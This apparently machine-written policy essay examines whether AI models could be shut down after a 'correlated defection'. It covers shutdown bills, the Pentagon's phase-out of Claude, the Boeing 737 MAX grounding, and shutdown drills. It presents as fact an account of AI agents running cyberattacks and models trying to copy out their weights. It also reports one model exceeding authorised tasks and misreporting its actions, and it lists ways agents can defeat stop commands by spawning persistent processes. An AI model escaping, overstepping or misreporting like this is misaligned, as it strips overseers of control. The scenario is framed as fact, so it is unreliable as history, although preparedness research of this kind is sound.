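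Legal liability can also reduce this conflict. CalMatters reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same week as the state's recommendations, seeking to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. If he wins, developers will expect to pay for more of the harm their models cause and should be more willing to shut a model down. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so liability is a weaker incentive to prevent the largest disasters.

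### What officials would know

Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI and supports H.R. 9917, says no law guarantees that the largest developers can shut down their own models. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, another supporter, says this ability also helps business, because developers who can stop their agents will win customers in higher-stakes markets. Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a requirement of this kind. The poll is evidence of support for having a shutdown switch, but not for giving the homeland security secretary control of it.

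Adam Thierer, of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, doubts that a government switch would work in the emergencies it is meant for. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he said the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He expects companies to meet the official standard and do no more, which would produce a "false baseline of safety". Newsom made a similar complaint about SB 1047, but because of the models it left out.

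Thierer is probably right about speed if the government has to learn of an incident from the company. Until OpenAI traced the July attack to its own agents, a secretary with full legal authority would have had nobody to send an order to. His second concern is weaker, because developers currently have no federal minimum to exceed, and a law would not stop a company from exceeding its own standard.

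California's recommendations would address the shortage of information by giving licensed testing organisations access to models throughout development and having them send regulators their unredacted findings. The state might also assign testers to companies, because testers that need a company's goodwill may hold back. Rif Saurous of the research organisation METR told a state senate hearing that auditors were under "soft pressure" to keep good relations with the AI companies. Officials with their own source of evidence would be better able to overrule a developer, or to reject a false accusation against one.

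### Political abuse

A shutdown power can also serve purposes unrelated to safety. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* notes that under H.R. 9917 the Trump administration would decide when to use it. Thierer calls a mandatory switch over any communications technology "extraordinarily dangerous" if abused, and raises constitutional free-speech concerns. In 2010, a proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly over similar fears.

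The June order makes this worry more than theoretical. Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should have such a power but with guardrails against arbitrary use, and Rozenshtein describes the order as the kind of abuse Amodei had warned against. The administration was openly hostile to Anthropic, and the evidence was in dispute. A sponsor of H.R. 9917 can answer that the order is a reason to pass the bill, which provides for defined incidents, consultation with two other officials, a report to Congress and a route to court. The June order came with none of these.

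The definitions protect companies less than they seem to. An early defection has usually done little harm, so a law that covers it has to rely on the model's conduct, which officials have more room to interpret than deaths or financial losses. They could call almost any surprising behaviour a "goal" that the developer did not intend. Raising the damage threshold would make the power harder to abuse, but it would also delay the order until the defection had done serious harm. A better safeguard would be to require evidence, such as server logs or a replay of the incident, that an independent technical body has checked. The body would need to work within hours.

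### A court's approval, before or after

Requiring court approval before an order would give the strongest protection against abuse. If approval added two days, the chance of finishing a response in time would fall by about 18%, however long the response took, because two days is a fifth of the average lead time. Judges would also depend on the same contested technical evidence as the officials.

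Under both H.R. 9917 and the California recommendations, a shutdown order takes effect before the developer can challenge it. The main difference is that under H.R. 9917 the secretary who issued the order reviews it first, while California's version would let the developer go straight to a judge. California's version would also require officials to lift the order when the imminent danger had passed.

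American food law offers another precedent. Under the Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011, the Food and Drug Administration must first give a company the chance to recall dangerous food voluntarily. If the company refuses, the agency can order it to stop distribution and must offer a hearing within two days. A similar rule for AI would let the developer act first but allow a regulator to overrule it, though the period for voluntary compliance would have to be limited to hours.

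An automatic end date would reduce the damage from a wrongful shutdown order. Federal courts limit emergency orders issued without hearing the other side to 14 days, unless a judge extends them. If shutdown orders expired the same way, an official could stop a model quickly but would need a judge to keep it off for longer. Two weeks might not be enough to find the cause of a real defection, so the judge would need the power to extend the order on evidence that the cause was still unknown.

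### Several deciders together

Requiring two parties to agree, like requiring two signals, misses more real defections. Suppose a developer would stop its model in 70% of real defections and needlessly in 2% of years, and an agency would do so in 50% of real defections and needlessly in 5% of years. The table uses the earlier formula, assumes a 10% chance that a correlated defection is coming within the year, and treats the two decisions as independent.

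| Who can stop the model | Real defections acted on | Needless shutdown in a year | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer only | 70% | 2% | 4.7 |
| Agency only | 50% | 5% | 3.1 |
| Either one | 85% | 6.9% | 5.3 |
| Both must agree | 35% | 0.1% | 2.4 |

Letting either the developer or the agency stop the model gives the best result with these numbers. The advantage over letting only the developer decide disappears if the agency orders a needless shutdown in more than about 12% of years, or one year in eight. Someone who thinks the June order was unjustified, and that later orders would be like it, could reasonably prefer to leave the decision to developers.

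The decisions would not really be independent. If an agency knows only what the developer reports, it adds nothing when the developer fails to notice a defection, though it still helps when the developer notices but refuses to act, which is the case CalMatters describes.

### Orders that stop at a border

Thierer objects that American law does not govern Chinese systems, so a mandate would burden US companies while leaving foreign models alone. In an early defection, the effect of a US order would depend on whose model had defected. If the developer is American, a US order can have worldwide effect, as the June order did. If the model is Chinese, H.R. 9917 could still apply, since its definitions do not require a company to be American. But the government could collect fines only from a company with assets or business within its reach, and it could investigate abroad only where local law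 allowed.

Other governments have less power over American models. The European Commission can have a model withdrawn from the EU market, but the developer could keep offering it elsewhere. If the defecting copies attacked European companies from servers outside the EU, the withdrawal would protect those companies only from the copies they had been using themselves.

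## Would a government or company shut down a model it depends on?

A government or company may have the legal power and technical means to shut down a model but keep it running because too much of its own work depends on the model. In 2026, the US Department of Defense took more than seven months to give up Anthropic's Claude models after the defense secretary ordered it to, even though the department was fighting Anthropic in court.

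### How dependence builds up

Economic dependence grows gradually as people get used to a model. Suppose the bank in the earlier example employed 40 clerks to reconcile its accounts before it started using an agent. For the first few months it keeps them all, and if the model goes down they can take over the same night. Two years later only five are left and the bank handles twice as many transactions, so the clerks could do about a sixteenth of the work. Hiring and training more would take months, and the people who knew the old procedure best have left.

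The rest of the bank has also adapted to the agent. Branches expect finished accounts at six in the morning, and auditors check the agent's logs where they once checked signatures. If competing banks use a different model, they stay open while this one catches up, and some of its customers leave for good. The bank might therefore accept a shutdown of every bank's agent but refuse to be the only one to stop.

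A firm can also depend heavily on AI but very little on any particular model. When the Pentagon labelled Anthropic, the maker of Claude, a supply chain risk, the defence contractor Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work relied on a single vendor, according to KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The company made this forecast before it had switched. Having several vendors helps less after a defection if the other models have the same fault, or if everyone moves to them on the same day.

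### What the usage figures leave out

The available statistics show that AI use is spreading, but they give little evidence of how much users depend on it. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of US firms telling the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier.

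Developers' revenue has grown much faster. Journalists usually report it as a run rate, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year. Reuters put Anthropic's above $65 billion at the end of July 2026, and Axios put OpenAI's near $70 billion in late September. Both figures come from unnamed sources.

The Census question counts a shop that writes its adverts with a chatbot and a hospital that schedules its operations with an agent as one user each. Revenue measures what customers pay, which can be very different from what they would lose in a shutdown. A firm might pay $5,000 a month for an agent that handles $50 million of payments a day, while another spends the same on a research tool it could easily go a week without. None of these figures shows how many customers could move to another model, or how quickly.

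McKinsey also found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit had stayed at 37%. Some of the others could probably stop using AI without much trouble. But if a firm and all its rivals have cut costs with AI and passed the savings on to customers, its profits will look the same as before, even though it would be in serious trouble if its own model stopped.

Better measures of dependence would be how much work stops on the first day and how long each part of it takes to move elsewhere. The Pentagon's experience gives a rough idea of how long moving takes.

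### The Pentagon gives up Claude

The dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to phase the model out. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 5 March. A memo the next day gave commanders and contractors 180 days to remove its products, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. In the memo, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wrote that adversaries could exploit weaknesses with "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter". She allowed exemptions for mission-critical activities that had no viable alternative.

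Claude was hard for the Pentagon to remove because other software depended on it. It was the first AI model the Pentagon had approved for its classified networks. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting, contained prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. In the meantime, some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Emil Michael, the defense undersecretary who publicly defended the decision, admitted, "This is not just Outlook where you could delete it from your desktop", according to The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*.

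Many of the people who had to carry out the order didn't want to. Military Times spoke to staff who were delaying the change, and to others who were preparing to return to Claude because they expected the dispute to end. One contractor said that IT staff had only just got military users comfortable with AI. They spoke anonymously, and the contractors among them earn money from such systems, but the later delay is consistent with their accounts.

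The Pentagon missed its deadline. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that the classified work was about to move. In October, an official told the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, but people familiar with the work said that it had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran (BBC account reprinted in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reported that a federal appeals court had upheld the supply-chain designation on 25 September. That ruling may have persuaded the remaining users that Claude was not coming back.

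If a model had defected and the lead time averaged ten days, a response that took 180 days would have about one chance in 66 million of finishing in time. But the Pentagon was acting because it disliked the supplier's terms, and nobody claimed that copies of Claude were attacking their operators. If officials had believed that, they could have blocked the model on their networks within hours and gone without the parts of Maven that relied on it. The seven months measure how long a large organisation needs to replace a model while continuing its work, including fighting a war.

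The case does show that officials who called a model an unacceptable risk could keep using it where it mattered most. Either they didn't believe their own description, or they thought losing Claude during a war would be worse. In June, the same government allowed no delay when it restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which hardly anyone depended on yet.

### Private and public losses

The Pentagon would have suffered if Claude had failed in battle, but a company deciding whether to withdraw its own model may suffer very little of the harm the model does.

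In the earlier example, a warning raises the chance of a correlated defection to 53%. A response that works 80% of the time then prevents 0.53 × 0.8 × 100, or about 42 units of harm on average. The shutdown loses 10 units, so society gains about 32 by stopping the model. But if the developer bears the whole loss from the shutdown and would suffer only a tenth of the harm from a defection, it saves itself about 4 units and loses 10, so it leaves the model on.

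Better evidence wouldn't change this developer's decision. Even if a defection were certain, stopping the model would save the developer 8 units, less than the 10 it would lose by doing so. It would have to bear at least 24% of the harm for a 53% chance of defection to be enough reason to stop.

A shutdown can also cost the developer more than it costs society. If customers move to a rival, the developer loses their payments, but the customers still get their work done. Suppose 6 of the 10 units are sales that go to rivals. Society then loses only 4 by stopping the model and gains 38 overall, while the developer is still about 6 units worse off.

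| | Harm prevented | Cost of stopping | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 42 | 10 | Gains 32 |
| Society, if 6 units of sales move to rivals | 42 | 4 | Gains 38 |
| Developer that bears a tenth of the harm | 4 | 10 | Loses 6 |
| Country that bears a quarter of the harm | 10.5 | 10 | Gains 0.5 |

As the last row shows, governments can face a similar problem. A country that would suffer a quarter of the worldwide harm but bear the whole economic cost of the shutdown gains almost nothing by acting. Its leaders may also expect voters to notice the outage and blame them for it, but give them no credit for preventing a disaster.

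The strongest reason to doubt this arithmetic is that it treats the harm as money. If a developer's executives believed that a correlated defection might kill them and their families, they would want to shut the model down even if they owned less than a quarter of the economy. So the example fits large thefts and damaged infrastructure better than it fits the worst outcomes. It also assumes that the executives accept the 53%, but people who stand to lose a lot of money from a warning are inclined to doubt it.

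Dependence can also make a shutdown a mistake for society as a whole. Suppose stopping the model would cost 50 units, because hospitals and payment systems can't work without it, and would prevent 42 units of harm. Refusing to shut it down would then be the better of the government's remaining options. If the cost starts at 10 and grows by half each year, it passes 42 after about three and a half years. A warning that would justify a shutdown after two years would no longer justify one after four.

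### Would catching a model in the act be enough?

Many people who worry about AI expect that developers would change course once they had caught a model plainly trying to escape. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, questioned this in a 2024 essay, *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?*

Shlegeris imagines a developer whose models do nearly all of its research. A reviewer finds that a model has written code that would have opened a connection from a secure server to an outside machine, so that the model could copy out its own weights. The developer trains the model not to do this, but some days later another instance tries something similar. The staff who were already worried now think the model is plotting against them. Their colleagues answer that models have always done strange things, that the worried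 staff have raised alarms before, and that competitors are only months behind and will not stop. Shlegeris thinks these colleagues could well win the argument.

That outcome can happen without anyone being reckless. Each explanation is reasonable on its own, since models do make odd mistakes, and a developer that has seen a hundred harmless ones will naturally suspect that a new one is harmless too. OpenAI's responders made this kind of judgement when they dismissed the alert of 27 June.

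Redwood Research also takes a more hopeful view in *Catching AIs red-handed*, which calls it plausible that developers will adopt a policy of no longer using a model once they have caught it trying to escape. Under this "catch-then-shut-down" policy, unlike in Shlegeris's story, the developer decides before it has a particular model to lose. But the developer would still have to follow the policy after catching a model, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause before any incident had tested it.

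A second objection is that developers have options other than carrying on as before or shutting down. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* starts from the possibility that developers will knowingly deploy scheming models, which pretend to cooperate while working against their operators. Even a developer that does so without good reason might drastically increase the share of its resources that goes to reducing the danger. That would help somewhat, but the suspect copies would still be running, so the benefit depends on whether the new precautions work before the lead time runs out.

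Shlegeris also chose a hard case. The developer in his scenario depends on the model for nearly all its research, and its lead over its rivals depends on that research. A defection would be much easier to act on if the model were less capable and the company had a good substitute. OpenAI's choices in July 2026 fit this pattern. It withdrew an internal research model but kept GPT-5.6 Sol, which had paying customers, in service. It had technical grounds for treating the two differently, but it also had far more to lose by withdrawing GPT-5.6 Sol.

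*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, imagines a company facing this choice. Researchers at an invented American company, OpenBrain, find worrying but inconclusive evidence that its best model, Agent-4, is working against them. A Chinese rival is only a few months behind. A committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the model, and the story has a different ending for each choice. In one, the committee accepts some quick fixes and keeps using the model. In the other, it restricts the model, and OpenBrain later shuts it down.

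The committee has the same evidence in both endings but votes differently. A story can't show which vote is more likely, but the writers evidently found both believable, even with evidence of misconduct no stronger than this and a rival close behind. Their later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026), makes the competition closer by giving OpenBrain two strong competitors, each only one month behind. A company in that position would lose its lead if it turned off its best model for five weeks, unless the others stopped too.

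### Withdrawing a model and holding one back

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Many users protested, some because they had grown attached to the older model's conversational style, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within a week. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good the following February. In its announcement, OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model on a given day.

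OpenAI had no safety reason in August to hold out against its customers, so the reversal doesn't predict what the company would do after a defection. It does show that people can depend on a model for reasons other than work. GPT-5 could do most of what GPT-4o did, but the people who wanted GPT-4o back didn't regard GPT-5 as a substitute. A developer that withdrew a popular model on suspicion, without being able to say much about its evidence, would face a similar protest and find it harder to answer.

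In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, against its commercial interest. It had planned to release the model in October as the successor to GPT-6 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, explains that in tests the model sometimes went beyond the tasks it was authorized to perform and did not always report accurately what it had done. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, and considers this a rare case of a major developer holding back a model on safety grounds.

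The fault was closely related to persistence, which customers want because it makes an agent more useful. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between making a model persist with difficult tasks and making sure that it does not take unauthorised steps, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI could have released the model with a warning, as software companies often do with flawed products, so its decision to pause the release is evidence that it will give up some revenue for safety.

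OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is weak evidence that it would withdraw a model already in use. No customer had built anything on GPT-6.1 Astra. Those who wanted it kept using GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI could still make most of the delayed sales if it fixed the problem. In the earlier example, the developer that bore a tenth of the harm would save itself about 4 units by acting. It would therefore hold back a release if that cost 1 unit, but refuse a withdrawal that cost 10. A company could make both choices without any change in its concern for safety.

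OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6 Astra is consistent with this. Mint also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the model more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, and OpenAI kept it on sale. Because the simulations involved no real targets, OpenAI may have been right to keep selling it. But customers can't tell from the GPT-6.1 decision what evidence would make OpenAI withdraw GPT-6 Astra.

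OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025 doesn't show whether a company would shut down a model it depends on, because users got back a version they already knew. No government or company has yet had to decide whether to shut down a model that many customers rely on and whose older versions are also under suspicion.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

After one Boeing 737 MAX crashed, a regulator had to decide whether to ground a plane in wide use. Every 737 MAX carried the same flight-control software, so a fault that brought down one could bring down others, much as one copy of an AI model defecting is evidence about how the other copies might behave.

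On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had led software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it. The fullest official account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, which is harshly critical of both Boeing and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

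Nine days after the crash, the FAA sent airlines an emergency directive that told pilots which existing procedure to follow if the nose moved down by itself. The directive didn't mention MCAS because FAA staff had deleted the name from a draft. They later explained that an unfamiliar term might confuse pilots in an emergency. Most MAX pilots learned of MCAS from a message Boeing sent three days after the directive. On 27 November, Boeing officials told the American Airlines pilots' union that a software fix would take perhaps "six weeks-ish".

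In December 2018 the FAA estimated that about 15 more 737 MAX aircraft would crash over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected the fault, according to an inspector general's review reported in American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

The FAA was deciding whether to let the fleet keep flying for the next few weeks. If 15 crashes were spread evenly over 30 years, there would be one every two years, and the chance of one during a six-week wait would be about 6%. It would have been lower still in 2018, because airlines had only a fraction of the aircraft they would eventually fly. Grounding the fleet was certain to be very expensive, so a short wait could look sensible. But the fix was not ready after six weeks, or after twelve, and each further delay could be justified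 in the same way as the first.

The estimate also depended heavily on a subjective guess about how often pilots would fail to cope with the fault, and a different guess could have changed the result a great deal, according to a National Academies review described in The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. If the number of crashes rose in proportion to that failure rate, doubling the rate would double the estimate to 30. In a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to the fault, compared with the four seconds assumed in FAA guidance. The House committee found no sign that Boeing had ever told the FAA about this result.

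On 10 March 2019, 132 days after the first 737 MAX crash, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March (FAA, *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline*, 2022) and was the last major aviation authority to do so.

Accounts of those three days differ. According to FLYING, FAA engineers noticed the similarity between the crashes and urged an immediate grounding, but senior officials overruled them. According to AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*, which covers the same inspector general's report, officials were waiting for more detailed data and did not override anyone. The difference had little practical effect, since American airlines kept flying the aircraft either way.

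The committee's staff blame regulatory capture at the FAA, meaning that the agency had come to serve the industry it oversees. But Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, told them that even what the agency had learned after the first crash raised no serious red flags for him, because the design relied on pilots to step in. He may simply have been wrong about the danger, rather than putting Boeing's profits ahead of passengers' lives. A regulator that had depended less on Boeing's engineers for information might have recognized the danger sooner.

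2LT's *Some US FAA staff said Boeing 737 MAX should be grounded* reports that once the United States grounded the MAX, it kept the aircraft out of service for 20 months, which cost Boeing more than $20 billion. So a government can stop the use of a product for a long time, even when the product matters to one of its largest exporters. Airlines could manage because they had other aircraft. American Airlines, for example, owned only 24 MAX jets at the time of the first crash, and the rest of its fleet did not use MCAS. An AI model that had replaced its substitutes would be harder to shut down.

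The inspector general later recommended that the FAA write down how it makes urgent decisions such as grounding a fleet, according to HSToday. The agency agreed more than four years after the crashes.

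## What preparation would make a shutdown usable?

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that leaders are more likely to order an emergency shutdown if they know the harm it causes will be manageable. He is considering drastic measures, such as cutting power or networks to stop an AI system that has escaped control, so he prioritizes food, medicine and electricity supplies that could survive them.

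The same reasoning applies to withdrawing a single model. In the earlier example, a shutdown that caused a loss of 50 units was a mistake, but the same warning would justify a shutdown if hospitals and payment systems could manage without the model for a month. Preparing them takes much longer than a ten-day lead time, so it has to happen before any warning.

### The 2023 framework

O'Brien and colleagues wrote *Deployment corrections* for developers that control access to their models. A deployment correction is any limit a developer puts on a model after releasing it. There are five kinds, which a developer can combine.

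| Kind of limit | Examples | What it would do to the bank's agent |
|---|---|---|
| On users | Block some customers, or serve only approved ones | Cut off the bank's account |
| On frequency | Cap requests per hour, or the number of users | Slow the agent, along with others like it |
| On capabilities | Filter answers, or reset sessions after a few steps | Make it lose track of a long task |
| On uses | Ban high-stakes work, or cut off tools | Let it read accounts but not call the payment system |
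| Shutdown | Pull the model from the market, or cut its power | Stop it, along with every other agent on the model |

The milder limits matter because a developer can impose them on weak evidence. Suppose a correlated defection would do 100 units of harm. If cutting off tools does 1 unit of harm and prevents the defection 60% of the time, it is worthwhile once the chance of a defection passes about 1.7%. A full shutdown that does 10 units of harm and works 80% of the time is worthwhile only above 12.5%.

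The framework from O'Brien and colleagues has four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. In preparation, the developer identifies threats, decides which events will trigger a response, and writes down who does what. It also has to keep control of access, so a partner that holds the weights should agree by contract to follow the developer's restrictions. Customers' contracts should allow for sudden restrictions and exempt these from any promise of uninterrupted service, since a developer that has promised customers a working model will feel pressure to switch a dangerous one back on. Contracts should also require customers in safety-critical work to keep a fallback, though O'Brien and colleagues concede that some will ignore this requirement or build a poor fallback.

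Staff who handle alerts should practise responding to the most likely events and the worst ones. They also need a procedure for behaviour nobody has seen before, including temporary limits they can impose while they investigate. In discussing who may stop a model, the framework cites Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on a production line halt it. A similar rule at OpenAI might have let the team that saw an agent reach the internet in May stop the work without having to persuade anyone else.

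In the monitoring stage, staff sort real incidents from false alarms and escalate the serious ones. In the execution stage, they limit the damage, fix the cause and move customers to their fallbacks, starting with safety-critical customers. In recovery, the developer reviews why its earlier checks missed the fault, and tests the repaired model with outside help before anyone can use it again. O'Brien and colleagues warn that recovery may be impossible if a base model seeks power whenever it gets access to outside resources.

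Essential customers cannot rely on an exemption from a shutdown. In one of the framework's scenarios, criminals use a leaked model to defeat the safeguards on another company's model. The company considers keeping approved customers online but decides against it, because the criminals could break into their accounts. Hospitals and emergency services on the approved list would lose the model too.

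The framework also suggests that developers pool the losses from a withdrawal, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs. This would help with the conflict of interest described earlier, in which a developer saved itself about 4 units by stopping its model but lost 10. If the pool covered more than 6 of those 10 units, stopping would be in the developer's interest. The pool would need rules to keep out companies that took more risks because others were sharing the losses.

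### What developers have adopted

Developers now do much of the monitoring that the framework recommended, at least for their own staff's use of AI. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) collects what leading companies have published about the agents that write their code. OpenAI reported that a monitoring model covers about 99.9% of its coding agents' traffic, and that alerts reach a human reviewer in about 30 minutes. In five months the company escalated roughly 1,000 moderately serious cases. At Anthropic, software filters the alerts and people read about 30 summaries a week. Anthropic said it did not evaluate how well its follow-up investigations catch misaligned models.

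Companies also use the milder limits. Anthropic's filters restricted Fable 5's capabilities, and OpenAI restricts who may use Astra's full hacking skills.

It is harder to find out who can order a stop. Carlucci and colleagues found that the published policies name an official who can approve a model's temporary internal use before its audit is complete, but nobody who can pause the model, restrict it or send its work to a weaker one. Companies may have given someone this authority without publishing it. Still, it is odd that the policies include a rule for expanding a model's use but no matching rule for reducing it, three years after the framework called for one.

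Fallbacks seem to have progressed least, since customers' software did not always switch models automatically when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June.

### Dependencies that prevent a stop

Carlucci and colleagues used methods from aviation and nuclear power, which look for accidents caused by the way parts of a system interact even when no single part breaks. They listed eight dangerous states that a developer's internal use of AI agents could get into, and turned each into requirements. In one of the eight, the deployment has created dependencies that prevent a safe rollback or shutdown. The requirements are:

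1. The developer must never create such a dependency, technical or operational, at any point while the system runs.
2. If one appears, the developer must detect it and restore the ability to roll back and shut down before the system continues with any action that affects safety.
3. If harm has already followed, the developer must stop the system some other way, such as by isolating its network or revoking its credentials, and redesign the deployment before using it again.

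The second requirement is the most demanding because under it, losing the off switch counts as an incident even if the model has behaved perfectly. Similarly, an airliner may not take off with certain safety equipment out of order.

The analysis has limits as evidence. It describes a generic developer, reconstructed from public documents, and covers only internal use. Language models drafted many of the accident scenarios, which the researchers then checked. The scenarios show what could go wrong, but not how often it does.

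The requirement would be much more expensive for customers. The bank in the earlier example kept only five of the 40 clerks who once reconciled its accounts, so it has an operational dependency on its agent. To follow the rule literally, it would have to hire clerks or limit the agent before using it for another night.

### How an operator could check

An operator cannot establish that a model is stoppable by reading a design document, because the dependencies that matter are often ones nobody wrote down. It could check in five steps:

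1. List every program that calls the model. Then block the model in a test copy of the system and see what else fails.
2. Trace the tools that staff would use to carry out the shutdown, including logins, alerts and the software that changes versions. If any of them needs the model, the operator has to replace it.
3. Stop the model for a small share of real traffic, and later for all of it. Some of the drills should come unannounced and at night.
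4. Record how long it takes to get from alert to order, from order to the last answer, and from there to a working fallback.
5. Repeat the drill after every new model or change in permissions.

The scenarios from Carlucci and colleagues suggest several problems to look for when preparing for a shutdown. A stop command may work only if the model cooperates. An agent may have started other programs that keep running after it stops, or it may hold a lock on a shared database, so that stopping it freezes everything else that uses the database. The system may also have moved the agent to another machine, so the command goes to the wrong one.

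If 30 drills in a row succeed, the operator can be about 95% confident that fewer than one stop in ten would fail under the same conditions. But conditions change, and Carlucci and colleagues describe how separate safeguards can weaken together over months because staff under pressure to work faster grant exceptions, drop alerts that never reveal a problem and review more code in the same time. They recommend that companies regularly report figures such as the delay between alert and intervention, and the number and age of exceptions. The public would see only totals, and an auditor would see the details, which could help an attacker if published.

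The second requirement is that if a drill fails, the operator removes the model's access to tools until the repair is complete. This is much less damaging than discovering the fault during a defection.

### Emergency plans

Governments need plans too, because a developer can't organise a country's hospitals. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined how well the US federal government could detect and respond to AI threats, with loss of control as one of three scenarios. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, found no clear threshold at which such an incident should set off an emergency response. It recommended that developers write escalation procedures, hold regular exercises and prepare fast, flexible containment measures.

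*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, focuses on a model's surroundings, such as what the system is for and where it runs, because researchers still understand little about how a model's abilities and inclinations lead to a loss of control. This focus helps with preparation because an operator can decide today not to give an agent the payment keys, even though nobody can yet reliably measure whether it would steal them.

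Later plans focus more on how to respond to a warning. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven indicators, including scheming and deception, so that technical staff and executives can agree on responses before a threshold is crossed. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidents, such as many agents competing for electricity faster than people can intervene, from deliberate resistance. Automatic circuit breakers suit accidents, and he thinks companies and regulators could install them now with little political difficulty. He recommends that officials respond to an AI system that adapts with escalating measures, authorising each in turn. He also warns against lifting the measures before the threat is removed, because dormant copies could start again.

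*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a "Robot Insurgency" exercise in which participants acted as the US National Security Council's senior committee and recommended a response. An exercise like this can reveal that two officials each think the other has the authority to act, but a government also needs technical drills to check that the off switch works.

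*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) reports that China has made AI part of its official emergency system. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, as a danger that needs monitoring and prevention. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines for generative AI services, with four levels of severity and four phases, from prevention to recovery. China's rules so far deal mainly with harmful content and security breaches, and Zhang and colleagues consider preparation for catastrophes underdeveloped. They propose requiring safety policies based on capability thresholds, the kind of commitment that Anthropic weakened in 2026.

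Western rules mostly concern reporting. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives developers two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. California requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's law allows 72 hours. If the lead time averages ten days, there is a 90% chance that it is longer than a 24-hour deadline and a 61% chance that it is longer than a five-day one. The EU code also asks developers to estimate when their models will pass the highest risk tier they have defined, so that authorities can plan in advance.

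### Who takes over the work

Suppose a withdrawn model served 40% of all demand for AI, and its rivals served the other 60% while running at 80% of their capacity. If total demand is 100 units, the rivals can handle 60 / 0.8 = 75 units, so they have 15 to spare. They could absorb 15 of the 40 displaced units, or 37.5%, and the other 25 would go unserved.

In general, rivals can take on all of a model's work only if its share of demand is no larger than the idle share of their capacity. If rivals are running at 80% of capacity, they can replace a model with at most 20% of the market. At 95%, they could take on only about 8% of the work of a model that served 40% of the market.

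If the rivals serve their existing customers first, the withdrawn model's customers bear all the losses. A hospital might lose access while a rival's customers continue to generate advertisements. If the rivals could instead drop the least valuable work, regardless of whose it was, the economy would lose its least important 25 units. That would require a government order, or contracts that let a developer ration its own customers in an emergency.

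Without such contracts, customers have to sort the 40 displaced units. The split below is invented.

| Type of work | Units | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous to stop, such as monitoring patients | 5 | Rivals take all of it, within the hour |
| Expensive to delay, such as payments and payroll | 12 | Rivals take 10, and staff do 2 by hand |
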